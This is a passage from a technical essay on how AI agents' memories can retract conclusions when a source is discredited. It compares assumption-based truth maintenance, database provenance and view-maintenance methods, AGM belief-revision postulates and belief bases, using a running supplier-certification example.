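Suppose the agent learns that the auditors never visited the site and copied their findings from the trade article. It declares {C} a nogood, because the audit no longer counts as an independent source, and adds a justification that derives the audit's findings from the article. If it added the justification without declaring the nogood, the label of the audit's findings would be {A} and {C}, and b3 would still appear to hold if the article were retracted.

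| Record | Label if the audit is independent | Label if the audit is copied |
|---|---|---|
| Audit's findings | {C} | {A} |
| b1 | {A} | {A} |
| b2 | {B} | {B} |
| b3 | {A, B} and {C} | {A} |
| Plan | {A, B} and {C} | {A} |

The label of b3 gets shorter because its two justifications now produce {A, B} and {A}, and the first contains the second. The email no longer matters to b3, since trusting the article is enough to accept the audit's findings. If the magazine retracts the article, only b2 keeps its support. The audit's findings, b1, b3 and the plan lose theirs.

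A justification-based TMS would give the same result if the agent recorded the copying and then retracted the article. Until the retraction, however, it would still label b3 "in", with two valid justifications. With an ATMS, the agent can see that the cancellation depends entirely on one magazine article while it still trusts the article and the backup supplier is still under contract. This is probably the best reason for an agent to keep labels. The labels reveal this dependence only if someone discovers and records the copying, because otherwise {C} stays in b3's label as if the audit were independent.

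### Sources that disagree

Return to the independent audit, and suppose again that the supplier sends a second email saying that delivery takes twenty days. Let E be the assumption that this email is right. The reasoner concludes that the supplier can't fill the March order, a belief with the label {E}. It then declares two contradictions:

- Delivery can't take both ten and twenty days, so {B, E} is a nogood.
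- The supplier can't be both able and unable to fill the order. Combining {E} with b3's environments gives {A, B, E} and {C, E}. The first already contains {B, E}, so only {C, E} is a new nogood.

The ATMS keeps both beliefs. The label of b3 is still {A, B} and {C}, and the label of the opposite belief is still {E}. The ATMS blocks any conclusion that needs both beliefs. If the reasoner tried to schedule the March order by combining b3 with the twenty-day delivery time, every environment for the schedule would contain a nogood, so the schedule's label would be empty. De Kleer criticised earlier systems for "overzealous contradiction avoidance" because they stopped work on one side of every conflict. An agent using an ATMS can explore both sides.

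The agent still has to choose a side before it acts. It can prepare by listing the largest sets of assumptions that contain no nogood, which here are {A, B, C} and {A, E}. The supplier's certification, b1, holds in both, so the agent can rely on it without settling the dispute. The plan to cancel the backup supplier holds only in the first, which is a good reason to wait. But the ATMS doesn't help the agent decide which email to believe.

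### How long labels can get

The number of environments can multiply when a belief depends on several others. Suppose a plan needs ten facts, and the agent has confirmed each with two independent sources. One source per fact is enough, so the plan's label contains 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 environments. With three sources per fact it contains 59,049, and with twenty facts and two sources each it contains more than a million. A justification-based TMS would need only 41 justifications for the twenty-fact plan, two for each fact and one for the plan. An agent that writes summaries could easily create a record that depends on twenty facts, and the label grows as the agent confirms those facts with more sources.

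Provan (1988), in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, gives an extreme example. A set of rules determines whether an odd or even number of *n* variables have the value 1. It needs only 4*n* + 1 clauses, but its minimal description has 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> parts, each of length *n*. For 20 variables, that is 81 clauses and more than half a million parts. A justification-based TMS can find a consistent labelling in time proportional to *n*. Updating existing labels after adding one clause also takes exponential time in the worst case. Provan also shows that constructing the overall solutions from the labels, a task like listing the two sets in the email dispute, is NP-hard.

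In the same report, Provan shows more broadly that for almost all Boolean expressions, the work of generating labels grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. This is less worrying than it sounds, because "almost all" refers to every logically possible expression, and most of these have so little structure that even writing them down takes exponential space. The odd-or-even example is more relevant because it starts from a short list of rules, and an agent's memory usually has only a few justifications per record.

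De Kleer argued that an ATMS could be practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, even though they have 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations. When most combinations are inconsistent, small nogoods rule out huge numbers of them without the ATMS having to examine each one. That works well for a program choosing between rival explanations of a fault. It helps an agent whose sources mostly agree less, because there are few nogoods to shorten the labels.

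### The same problem in databases

Databases often store tables computed from other tables so that they can answer queries quickly. When someone deletes a row from an original table, the system has to find the derived rows that depended on it. Original rows correspond to an agent's sources, and derived rows to its conclusions.

In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) record the origin of each derived row as a polynomial. They multiply the symbols of rows used together and add the terms for alternative derivations, so b3 is *AB* + *C*. Setting a symbol to 0 retracts that source, and setting the others to 1 gives the number of derivations left. The value of b3 is 2 at the start, 1 once the article is retracted, and 0 once the audit is retracted too. Green and colleagues wanted these records so that ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system, could apply rules about whom to trust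 and carry deletions through to derived data.

One of their examples shows why a list of contributing sources isn't enough. Two rows in a query's answer both draw on the original rows *r* and *s*, so their source lists would be identical. But the polynomials recording their derivations are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If *s* is unreliable, the first row still has two derivations from *r*, while the second has none left. An ATMS would also separate the rows, labeling them {*r*} and {*s*}. These labels are enough to decide which rows survive, but they don't record how many derivations each row has or how often a derivation uses the same source.

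Circular support makes the polynomials infinite. When b1 and b3 support each other, every trip round the loop counts as another derivation, and b3's polynomial becomes

(*AB* + *C*)(1 + *B* + *B*² + *B*³ + …).

Green and colleagues can represent this as an infinite series. To check only whether a row holds, they make the calculation finite by keeping a new derivation only if it is smaller than those already found. An ATMS gets a finite label in much the same way, by deleting environments that contain others.

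Database systems also have two standard methods that require much less record-keeping. The first is *counting*. In *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993) store the number of alternative derivations of each row. The system reduces the count when a derivation fails and deletes the row when the count reaches zero. In the supplier example, b3's count falls from two to one when the article is retracted, and to zero when the audit is retracted.

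Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, explain that counting can be optimal when there are no loops, because it can examine only the rule applications that the update changes. Counting can give the wrong answer if there are loops, because b1 and b3 would each keep the other's count above zero after the article and the audit were removed.

The second method, *delete-and-rederive*, handles loops correctly. It deletes everything that depends on the lost row, then restores whatever has another derivation, along with whatever follows from the restored rows. This closely resembles the two-phase relabelling in a justification-based TMS and works for the same reason.

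The weakness of this approach is that it wastes work. If 5,000 conclusions depend on an article and 4,900 of them have other support, the system deletes all 5,000 and then restores 4,900. Finding the other support can also be slow if the system hasn't stored its derivations and has to search its rules for new ones. In an example from Hu and colleagues, deriving a table takes a number of steps proportional to *n*, but checking what to restore after a deletion takes a number proportional to *n*². An agent that stores its justifications can look up the other support, while one that doesn't might have to ask a language model to find new support for every deleted conclusion.

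Hu and colleagues combine the two methods by counting derivations that use recursive rules, which can create loops, separately from those that don't. A row can stay if it still has a non-recursive derivation. The audit gives b3 one, so the system wouldn't need to delete b3 when the article was removed. In their tests, the combined methods were usually faster than the originals, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

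No method is best for every update. In *Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations Revisited*, Motik, Nenov and colleagues (2019) compared delete-and-rederive with two new methods. One was a more elaborate form of counting that can handle recursion. The other looked for surviving derivations during deletion to reduce unnecessary deletions, and it worked well for most small updates. Counting, and sometimes delete-and-rederive, worked better for large ones. An agent that loses one article at a time would usually make small updates, so it would probably benefit from looking for other support during deletion.

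### Choosing by the number of sources

An ATMS suits a memory with thousands of records but few sources, such as one that an agent fills from ten company databases. No environment in a label can contain another, so with ten sources a label can hold at most 252 environments, however many records and justifications there are. Even if every label in a memory of 10,000 records reached that limit, the environments would take up only about 20 megabytes at eight bytes each. The agent could then check any combination of sources by look-up.

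With twenty sources, the maximum rises to 184,756 environments per label. Most labels would be far shorter, but the agent couldn't count on every update being quick. A justification-based TMS is the safer choice for a research agent that reads thousands of web pages, and a single retraction doesn't require labels. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that checks conversations with language models and carries out retractions by following recorded dependencies. This takes time proportional to the size of the record and needs no call to a language model.

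Reiter and de Kleer (1987) describe a similar choice in *Foundations of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*. A system can store clauses as they arrive, which makes updates fast but queries about minimal support slow, or it can work out the answers in advance, which makes updates slow but queries fast. They recommend the first approach when updates are frequent and queries are rare. This is the case for an agent that adds to its memory at every step but only occasionally needs to know which combinations of sources a plan could do without.

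Such an agent can still get much of the benefit of labels. To check whether a plan depends on any single source, it can retract each source in turn, relabel the network and see whether the plan survives. With 1,000 sources and a network of 120,000 entries, the check covers about 120 million entries, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. Once the agent had recorded the copying, the check would show that the plan depended on the trade article. Checking every pair of sources would take about 500 times as long, so the agent might do that only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

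## What do the AGM postulates require when a source is discredited?

The AGM postulates are conditions that any rational change of belief is supposed to satisfy, however it is implemented. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the theory its name, published it in 1985. The theory deals with sentences rather than sources. When an agent gives up the sentence "the trade article is reliable", the postulates allow it to either drop or keep the conclusion that the supplier is certified. In a later version of the theory, which works on stored sentences, the agent drops the conclusion too, unless it has also saved that conclusion as a separate fact.

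### Belief sets and three ways to change them

The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set* *K*, which contains every sentence that follows from it. This is written *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*K*) is the set of logical consequences of *K*. An agent that believes the supplier is certified therefore also believes that the supplier is certified or bankrupt, along with infinitely many other sentences, more than any program could store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) follows the philosopher Isaac Levi in interpreting a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing.

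There are three operations on a belief set:

- **Expansion**, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and everything that then follows.
- **Contraction**, *K* ÷ *p*, gives up *p* and adds nothing.
- **Revision**, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and gives up whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as a contraction followed by an expansion: *K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*. To accept that delivery takes twenty days, the agent first gives up the belief that it doesn't, then adds the new figure. Contraction also looks like the natural way to handle a retraction.

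Contraction has six basic postulates:

| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ÷ *p* = Cn(*K* ÷ *p*) | The result is a belief set |
| Success | If *p* is not a logical truth, *p* ∉ *K* ÷ *p* | The agent no longer believes *p* |
| Inclusion | *K* ÷ *p* ⊆ *K* | The agent gains no new beliefs |
| Vacuity | If *p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ÷ *p* = *K* | Giving up something the agent doesn't believe changes nothing |
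| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, *K* ÷ *p* = *K* ÷ *q* | Wording makes no difference |
| Recovery | *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p* | Adding *p* back restores everything the agent lost |

Recovery is the only one of the six basic AGM postulates for contraction that stops an agent from giving up too much when it retracts a belief. An agent that forgot everything it knew whenever it gave up a belief would satisfy the other five.

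The success postulate means that an agent can't retract a source simply by contracting the source's claims. If the agent responds to the article's retraction by contracting "the supplier is certified", it must give up that belief even if a government register also lists the certificate.

### Choosing what to give up

Suppose the agent believes that the supplier is certified (*c*) and that it delivers in ten days (*d*), and then has to give up the belief that both are true. It could drop either one. In AGM theory, the options are called *remainders*, the largest parts of the belief set that do not imply the unwanted sentence. If the agent's language has no sentences about anything else, the three remainders are the consequences of *c*, the consequences of *d*, and the consequences of "*c* if and only if *d*".

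In *partial meet contraction*, a *selection function* picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the beliefs they have in common. If the function picks the first two, the agent still believes that at least one of *c* and *d* is true. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a belief set satisfies the six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

The postulates allow many bad choices. Nebel (1989), in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision*, describes two extremes when new information contradicts an old belief. If the agent always selects every remainder, revision leaves it with only the new sentence and its consequences. If it always selects exactly one, revision gives it an opinion on every question, so an email that contradicts a belief about delivery times could leave it convinced that it will rain in Lisbon on a particular day in 2090,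 or that it won't.

Gärdenfors proposed guiding the choice by *entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature would normally rank above a single observation. When the agent gives up *p*, it keeps another belief *q* if "*p* or *q*" ranks strictly above *p*. Contractions of this kind satisfy two further postulates about giving up conjunctions. But someone has to supply the ranking, and Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives limited guidance on where to get it. The same problem arose in Doyle's backtracker, which had to choose which assumption to defeat.

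### Cleopatra and the historical novel

Recovery is the most disputed postulate, and one of the best-known counterexamples involves a discredited source. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son (*s*) and a daughter (*d*). A knowledgeable friend then explains that the book is a historical novel, so the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child (*s* ∨ *d*). Soon afterwards, the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. The reader should now believe *s* ∨ *d* without believing either *s* or *d* in particular, but Recovery makes this impossible:

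1. At the start, *K* contains *s*. It therefore also contains (*s* ∨ *d*) → *s*, or "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", because a conditional of this kind follows from its second half.
2. The reader contracts by *s* ∨ *d*. Success removes *s* ∨ *d*, and *s* and *d* have to go with it because each of them implies it.
3. Recovery requires that adding *s* ∨ *d* back would restore *s*. That can happen only if the contracted set still contains (*s* ∨ *d*) → *s*, so the reader must keep this conditional. By the same argument, the reader must keep (*s* ∨ *d*) → *d*.
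4. The reader learns that Cleopatra had a child and adds *s* ∨ *d*. Together with the two conditionals, this implies both *s* and *d*.

The reader again believes in a son and a daughter, although the only source for either was a novel. The problem comes from the conditionals in line 3, which the reader believed only because of *s* and *d*, which in turn rested only on the book. A truth maintenance system would have recorded these links and withdrawn the conditionals along with the book, but a belief set cannot record them. Nebel quotes Gärdenfors acknowledging this limitation and naming it as one of the motives behind Doyle's system.

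A purchasing agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the trade article said that the supplier held both a safety certificate and an environmental one. After the retraction, the agent finds a register showing that the supplier holds at least one of the two. Under Recovery, it would again believe that the supplier holds both.

Recovery can restore a belief even when the new information differs from the sentence the agent gave up. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. They give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter. This implies that he is a criminal, so Recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

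Recovery gives better results when the agent gives up a belief by mistake. Someone who stops believing that they have a dollar in their pocket, and then believes it again, seems to return to where they started. Nebel also defends Recovery on practical grounds, since a database without it might be unable to undo a contraction. The right response depends on why the belief came back. The reader should recover everything if the friend was wrong and the book is a real history, but only "Cleopatra had a child" if a different source supports just that. An operation that receives only the sentence *s* ∨ *d* can't distinguish these cases.

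Removing Recovery while keeping belief sets has proved difficult. One attempt, called severe withdrawal, has the side effect that any two beliefs that aren't logical truths include at least one that the agent can't give up without also losing the other. Someone who stops believing that their car is outside the house might have to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. The encyclopedia describes finding a plausible alternative as an open problem.

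### Storing only some of the sentences

A *belief base* is the finite set of sentences an agent has stored. The agent also believes whatever these sentences imply, but it loses a derived belief when they no longer imply it.

This solves the Cleopatra problem. The reader's base is {*s*, *d*}. Both sentences imply *s* ∨ *d*, so contracting by *s* ∨ *d* removes both and leaves the base empty. The two conditionals were never in the base, so they disappear as well. When the reliable source reports that Cleopatra had a child, the base becomes {*s* ∨ *d*}. The reader now believes she had a child without believing specifically that she had a son or that she had a daughter, so recovery fails, as it should here.

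Two belief bases can have the same consequences, and therefore the same belief set, but respond differently to new information. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe stores these as two separate beliefs. Bob stores the first, plus the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob now expects her not to.

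For belief bases, a postulate called *Relevance* replaces Recovery. Like Recovery, it prevents needless losses: the agent may remove a sentence only if it helps to imply the one being given up. Formally, if contracting a base *A* by *p* removes a sentence *q*, there must be a subset *A′* of *A* that includes everything the agent kept and does not imply *p*, but would imply *p* if *q* were added.

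One way to contract a base by *p* is to find every *kernel* of *p* (a minimal set of stored sentences that implies *p*) and remove at least one sentence from each. Kernels resemble the environments in an assumption-based TMS, but they also include the stored rules.

Nebel gives an example with two stored sentences: "the device is OK" and "if the device is OK, the output voltage is 5V". If the agent gives up the first, it automatically loses the belief that the voltage is 5V. Nebel concludes that a theory of belief change doesn't need separate machinery for tracking reasons, because the right contraction operation produces the same effect.

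That works only when the stored sentences logically imply the conclusion. A language model might conclude from the certificate and the delivery time that the supplier can fill the March order, but this doesn't follow by logic alone. The agent would also have to store "if the supplier is certified and delivers in ten days, it can fill the March order", which serves as a justification.

Nebel also shows that adding one extra sentence to a contracted base makes the operation satisfy Recovery, and that revision gives the same results with or without that sentence. Whether to add it therefore matters only when an agent retracts something without replacing it.

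### Storing the source as well as the claim

To make a retraction work in a belief base, the agent can store three entries for the article instead of one:

1. The article contains the claim that the supplier is certified.
2. If the article is reliable and contains that claim, the supplier is certified.
3. The article is reliable.

Together the three entries imply b1, the belief that the supplier is certified, so the agent doesn't need to store b1 itself. When the magazine retracts the article, the agent contracts by entry 3. It keeps the other two entries, which are still true, but they imply neither that the supplier is certified nor that it is uncertified. The same is true if the agent goes further and revises by "the article is not reliable".

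If b1 also follows from three similar entries for a government register, the agent keeps it. If the magazine reinstates the article, adding entry 3 back restores b1. The agent can therefore undo a retraction without Recovery, which answers Nebel's practical worry. If a different source confirms only part of the article, the agent regains only that part.

But suppose the agent has also saved "the supplier is certified" as an entry of its own, perhaps by writing it in a file of notes:

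| Stored at the start | Left after giving up "the article is reliable" | Does the agent still believe b1? |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1, 2 and 3 | Entries 1 and 2 | No |
| Entries 1, 2 and 3, and b1 | Entries 1 and 2, and b1 | Yes |
| Only b1 | b1 | Yes |

In the second row, Relevance requires the agent to keep b1. The sentence "the supplier is certified" doesn't help to imply that the article is reliable, so removing it would be a needless loss. In the third row, the agent has no belief about the article to give up, so nothing changes.

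The theory treats every entry in a base as a belief that the agent holds independently of the others. If an agent saves all its conclusions as plain facts, an operation that obeys the postulates will therefore not withdraw any of them when a source is discredited. A better contraction method can't fix this, because the fault is in what the agent stored.

An agent still needs to save its conclusions, but it can mark them as derived, keep them outside the base, and use them only while the base supports them. A TMS tracks this support with its in and out labels.

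The original theory treats the first two rows identically because their belief sets are the same. The agent may keep or lose b1, depending on which remainders it selects, and either choice satisfies all six postulates. Whether an agent should track reasons at all is a separate dispute.

What the agent keeps also depends on how it divides its entries. Nebel points out that if a base contains only the sentence "*a* and *b*", giving up *a* leaves nothing. An agent that writes "the supplier is certified and delivers in ten days" as one entry will lose the delivery time when it gives up the claim that the supplier is certified.

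### Refusing new information

Revision has its own Success postulate, *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p*, which requires the agent to believe any new sentence and give up older beliefs that conflict with it. This is dangerous for an agent that reads emails from strangers. Storing sources separately makes it safer, because the agent can accept that an email contains the claim that delivery takes twenty days and decide separately whether the email is reliable.

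*Non-prioritised* models of belief change drop this postulate, so the agent can refuse a new sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several:

- In **semi-revision**, the agent adds the sentence to its base and then restores consistency by giving up either the new sentence or some of the old ones, depending on which have more value.
- In **screened revision**, which Makinson proposed, the agent has a protected core of beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts it.
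- In **credibility-limited revision**, the agent accepts a sentence only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences.
- In **selective revision**, the agent can accept part of the information. It might believe that delivery takes more than ten days without accepting the exact figure of twenty.

In these models, an agent evaluates a sentence by its content, regardless of its source. If the supplier and a stranger both write "delivery takes twenty days", the agent must treat the two messages alike unless it has also stored who sent them.

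*Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, proposes a simple rule of this kind for agent memory. The rule would accept an update only if the stored facts remain consistent with an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. If an update only adds facts, the earlier of two conflicting claims stays, so a mistaken figure of ten days would keep out the correct figure of twenty. The proposal also attaches a source and a time to every item, but does not link the item to the conclusions later drawn from it.

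### The cost of exact revision

Almeida and Casals describe exact AGM revision as co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method is always fast, as with unrestricted out-lists in a TMS. Revision is hard because it requires checking what a set of sentences implies. With *n* independent statements there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of true and false, and in the worst case a program may have to consider a large share of them. Approximate methods are faster, but Almeida and Casals note that researchers still have a poor understanding of how approximation affects the theory's guarantees.

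An agent that only needs to retract sources can avoid most of this work. If nothing else in its base implies that the article is reliable, the agent can contract by that sentence by deleting one entry. It can then follow its stored rules forward to see which conclusions remain, much as a TMS without out-lists does. Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for real agents, and that the systems of the 1970s and 1980s probably hold useful lessons for building them.

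### A graph memory that claims the postulates

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, applies the AGM theory to Kumiho, an implemented memory system. Each item in Kumiho has a series of versions that never change, and movable tags mark which versions are current. The belief base is the contents of all tagged versions. To revise a belief, the system creates a new version, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves the tag. To remove a belief, which AGM calls contraction, the system either removes the tag from every version containing that belief or marks the item as deprecated so that searches skip it.

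Park claims to prove five of the basic postulates for revision: Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. Park also claims that contraction satisfies Relevance and a similar postulate, Core-retainment. Two supplementary postulates for revision remain open because Park hasn't constructed an entrenchment ordering.

Park rejects the Recovery postulate. If one version contains *A*, *B* and *C*, contracting by *A* takes the whole version out of use, and adding *A* again creates a new version that contains only *A*. The old state can be restored by moving the tag to the earlier version. Undoing a change is therefore separate from learning the same thing again, a distinction that Recovery does not make.

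The proofs cover a very simple logic. Each stored belief is a triple of an item, a field and a value, such as (colour preference, summary, "cool tones"), and no triple implies or contradicts any other. The logic includes "and", "or", "not" and "if", but only so that Park can state the postulates. The running system never computes what its beliefs imply. Park chose this logic partly because earlier researchers had proved that several richer logics used for web ontologies can't satisfy the AGM postulates.

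Some of the proofs fail even within this logic. The proof of Consistency relies on the assumption that two different triples can never contradict each other. On that assumption, "cool tones" is compatible with "warm tones", so Vacuity requires an agent that already holds "warm tones" to keep it after learning "cool tones". In Park's worked example, however, the new preference replaces the old one. That is sensible, but it means the operation can't satisfy Vacuity in the logic that guarantees Consistency.

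The proofs of Relevance and Core-retainment have a similar gap. Contracting by *A* also removes any belief *B* stored in the same version, but both postulates allow this only if *B* helps to imply *A*. Park concedes that it doesn't and argues that being stored together is enough of a connection, but that doesn't satisfy the postulates. They do hold if each version contains only one belief, which Park offers as an option but not as the default.

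Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated tests of the postulates, including ten rapid revisions of one item and chains of four dependent records. These tests can find programming errors, but they can't repair a proof that fails for a whole class of cases. The guarantees also don't extend beyond the belief base to search results. After a user changed their favourite colour from blue to black, a search returned both records and ranked blue higher, with a score of 4.70 against 3.27. Kumiho relied on instructing the language model to prefer the newer record.

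Retracting a record in Kumiho doesn't automatically retract the records derived from it. The system can store links showing which records depend on which, and its AnalyzeImpact function follows these links to list all the dependent records, up to ten links away by default. Park deliberately keeps this list out of the belief base so that following links can't change what the agent believes.

In the supplier example, contracting the article's record would leave b1, b3 and the plan in place. If the agent had stored the links, AnalyzeImpact could list all three, and the agent would then have to decide what to do with each one. Since the links don't show which supports are needed together, a language model would have to work out again that the audit alone is enough to keep b3.

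## Is it worth keeping the reasons at all?

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether a rational agent needs its reasons once it has reached a conclusion. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, sets out the two positions. On a *foundations theory*, an agent tracks the justifications for its beliefs and accepts no belief without one. When something changes, it gives up every belief that has lost its justification and adds every belief that has become justified. On a *coherence theory*, an agent judges a belief only by how it fits with its other beliefs, regardless of where it came from. It keeps its beliefs consistent and changes them as little as it can.

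A truth maintenance system follows the foundations theory, and most writers read the AGM theory as a coherence theory. If the magazine retracts its article and nothing else supports b1, the belief that the supplier is certified, a foundations theory requires the agent to drop b1. A coherence theory allows the agent to keep it, because b1 doesn't conflict with anything else the agent believes, including the news that the article was unreliable.

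### The case against keeping reasons

In *Change in View*, Harman (1986) argued that people should avoid cluttering their minds, because they can store and retrieve only so much and will never again need most of their reasons for old beliefs. Many people know the capital of Australia without remembering where they learned it. If a belief were rational only while its holder had the reason for it, most of what people believe would be irrational, which Harman thought absurd. He proposed that people are justified in continuing to accept something unless they have a special reason not to.

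In *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990, reprinted 1992), Gärdenfors gave three objections to storing reasons. He thought keeping track of sources takes far more effort than it is worth, since justifications rarely fail and most beliefs would stay justified anyway. He agreed with Harman that people do not think this way. And he argued that stored reasons are superfluous, because the entrenchment ranking that guides an AGM agent already contains the information.

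Gärdenfors illustrates this last point with an agent that believes that it is raining (*r*), that Oscar is wearing his hat (*h*), and that Oscar wears his hat if it is raining. The agent then has to give up *r*. Under the AGM rule, it keeps *h* only if "*r* or *h*" ranks above *r*. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat, "*r* or *h*" ranks no higher than *r*, so the agent gives up both beliefs. If he wears it in all weathers, "*r* or *h*" ranks higher, so the agent keeps *h*. Gärdenfors therefore considered Wolfgang Spohn's definition, under which *r* is a reason for *h* when the agent believes both and giving up *r* means giving up *h* too.

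The same paper describes an agent that discovers a measuring instrument is faulty and has to give up the beliefs it based on the readings. To do this, the agent must be able to tell which beliefs those are. So Gärdenfors was proposing to store this information in another form, not to do without it.

### People who keep discredited beliefs

The psychological objection rests on experiments in which people kept a belief after losing all the evidence for it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two of them, with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The participants tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them they had done well or badly. The experimenters then revealed that they had assigned these results at random beforehand. The participants accepted this, but their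 estimates of their own ability still followed the false result. Observers who had watched the test and heard the explanation made the same mistake. Generally, only an explicit discussion of this tendency corrected participants' views of themselves.

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) found the same effect for a general belief based on only two cases. Stanford students read about one successful and one failed firefighter and each one's answers to a test of risk-taking. Half the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risks, and the other half that he avoided them. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. Later the experimenters told most of the students that the cases were invented, and asked all of them what they personally believed.

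In one question, students estimated what share of good and bad firefighters' answers to five new problems would be risky. The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points. Each group had ten students.

| Treatment | Saw risk-taking succeed | Saw caution succeed | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
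| Wrote an explanation, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Students who had explained the pattern kept most of the difference in their beliefs, while those who had not explained it lost more than half. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an explanation still supports the conclusion after the evidence is withdrawn. Someone who has worked out that firefighters must take risks to rescue people can forget that the idea came only from the invented cases.

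An agent that writes explanatory notes could make the same mistake. After reading that the supplier is certified, it might add a note that the company evidently invests in quality control, and later count that note as evidence for the certificate. A TMS would withdraw the note along with b1, provided the agent had recorded that it derived the note from b1.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a belief can sometimes be reasonable, because even invented cases may remind someone of sound evidence or draw attention to a real mechanism. But the two groups of students ended up with opposite beliefs, so at least one group was wrong.

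Harman took such results to show that people don't track their justifications, so they can't tell when new evidence undermines an old belief. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that keeping the belief is irrational even on a coherence theory. Harman's own theory includes a rule of "positive undermining", under which people should give up a belief if they believe their reasons for it were no good, and the students had just learned that their reasons were no good.

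Both theories can require an agent to withdraw b1 if it knows that b1 came from the retracted article. The remaining dispute is whether the agent should store that connection, and an agent that hasn't stored it will never apply the rule.

Both theories can treat lost evidence differently from bad evidence. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that agents whose evidence deteriorates over time should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, because dropping them would predictably make the agents less accurate. If a purchasing agent deletes its copy of the trade article to save space, the deletion gives it no reason to doubt b1. A TMS correctly keeps b1 in this case as long as the node for the article stays in, since it never reads the article's text.

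### Doyle's replies

Doyle, whose 1979 program was the critics' main example of a foundations theory, answered them in his 1992 paper. He pointed out that a useful program need not think as people do, and that people might even prefer one that doesn't if it does better than they would unaided. He also thought it unfair to demand both efficiency and psychological realism, because brains and computers are good at different things. A program that records reasons doesn't have to act on all of them. He and Michael Wellman had designed one that used its reasons to revise beliefs only when convenient.

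Harman's conservatism is easy to build into a TMS. The first time a belief α comes in, the program adds the reason ({}, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α). From then on, α stays in until someone challenges it, even if its original support fails. An agent could add this reason to a note about date formats, where a mistake does little harm, and leave it off the plan to cancel the backup supplier. A foundations system can therefore be conservative about some beliefs and strict about others.

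On cost, Doyle observed that Gärdenfors had offered no figures for either approach. Revising beliefs with a ranking that never changes takes exponential time in the worst case, while a TMS without out-lists needs at most cubic time. But the ranking can't stay fixed if it is supposed to contain the agent's reasons, because the agent acquires a new reason with every inference. Doyle argued that maintaining such a ranking must cost at least as much as maintaining the reasons:

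1. Suppose the ranking captures everything in the reasons.
2. Then a program could translate its reasons into a ranking and use the ranking to work out which beliefs to keep.
3. That would itself be a method of revising beliefs from reasons, so apart from the translation it can't be faster than the fastest such method.

The argument has a gap because, as Doyle acknowledged, the translation might account for much of the work. He also had no exact analysis of how much work it takes to update a ranking. Even so, two of Gärdenfors's objections are now in tension. A ranking might take less work to maintain because it leaves out some of the reasons, but then it doesn't make those reasons superfluous.

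Reasons are also easier to supply than a ranking. When a language model concludes b3 from b1 and b2, it can just record that step, whereas to update a ranking it would have to place b3 relative to everything else it believes. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, argued that most subjects are too incomplete and ambiguous to yield a full ranking. The guidelines people use, such as preferring recent information or a more authoritative source, cover only some cases and often conflict. He proved that no method of combining such partial preferences satisfies every condition one would want.

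Spohn's definition of a reason also fails in the supplier example. The belief b3, that the supplier can fill the March order, rests on the article and email together, and separately on the site audit. If the agent gives up only the audit or only the article, b3 stays, so neither counts as a reason for b3. By this definition, a belief with two independent justifications has no reasons among its sources. Doyle doubted that any definition comparing only two beliefs and their logical combinations could fix this.

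A ranking also can't keep a justification that is temporarily out of use, as a TMS can. AGM theory puts every sentence the agent doesn't believe at the bottom of the ranking, so once the agent no longer believes either the article or b1, the ranking doesn't show that one supported the other.

### Two theories that turn out to be equivalent

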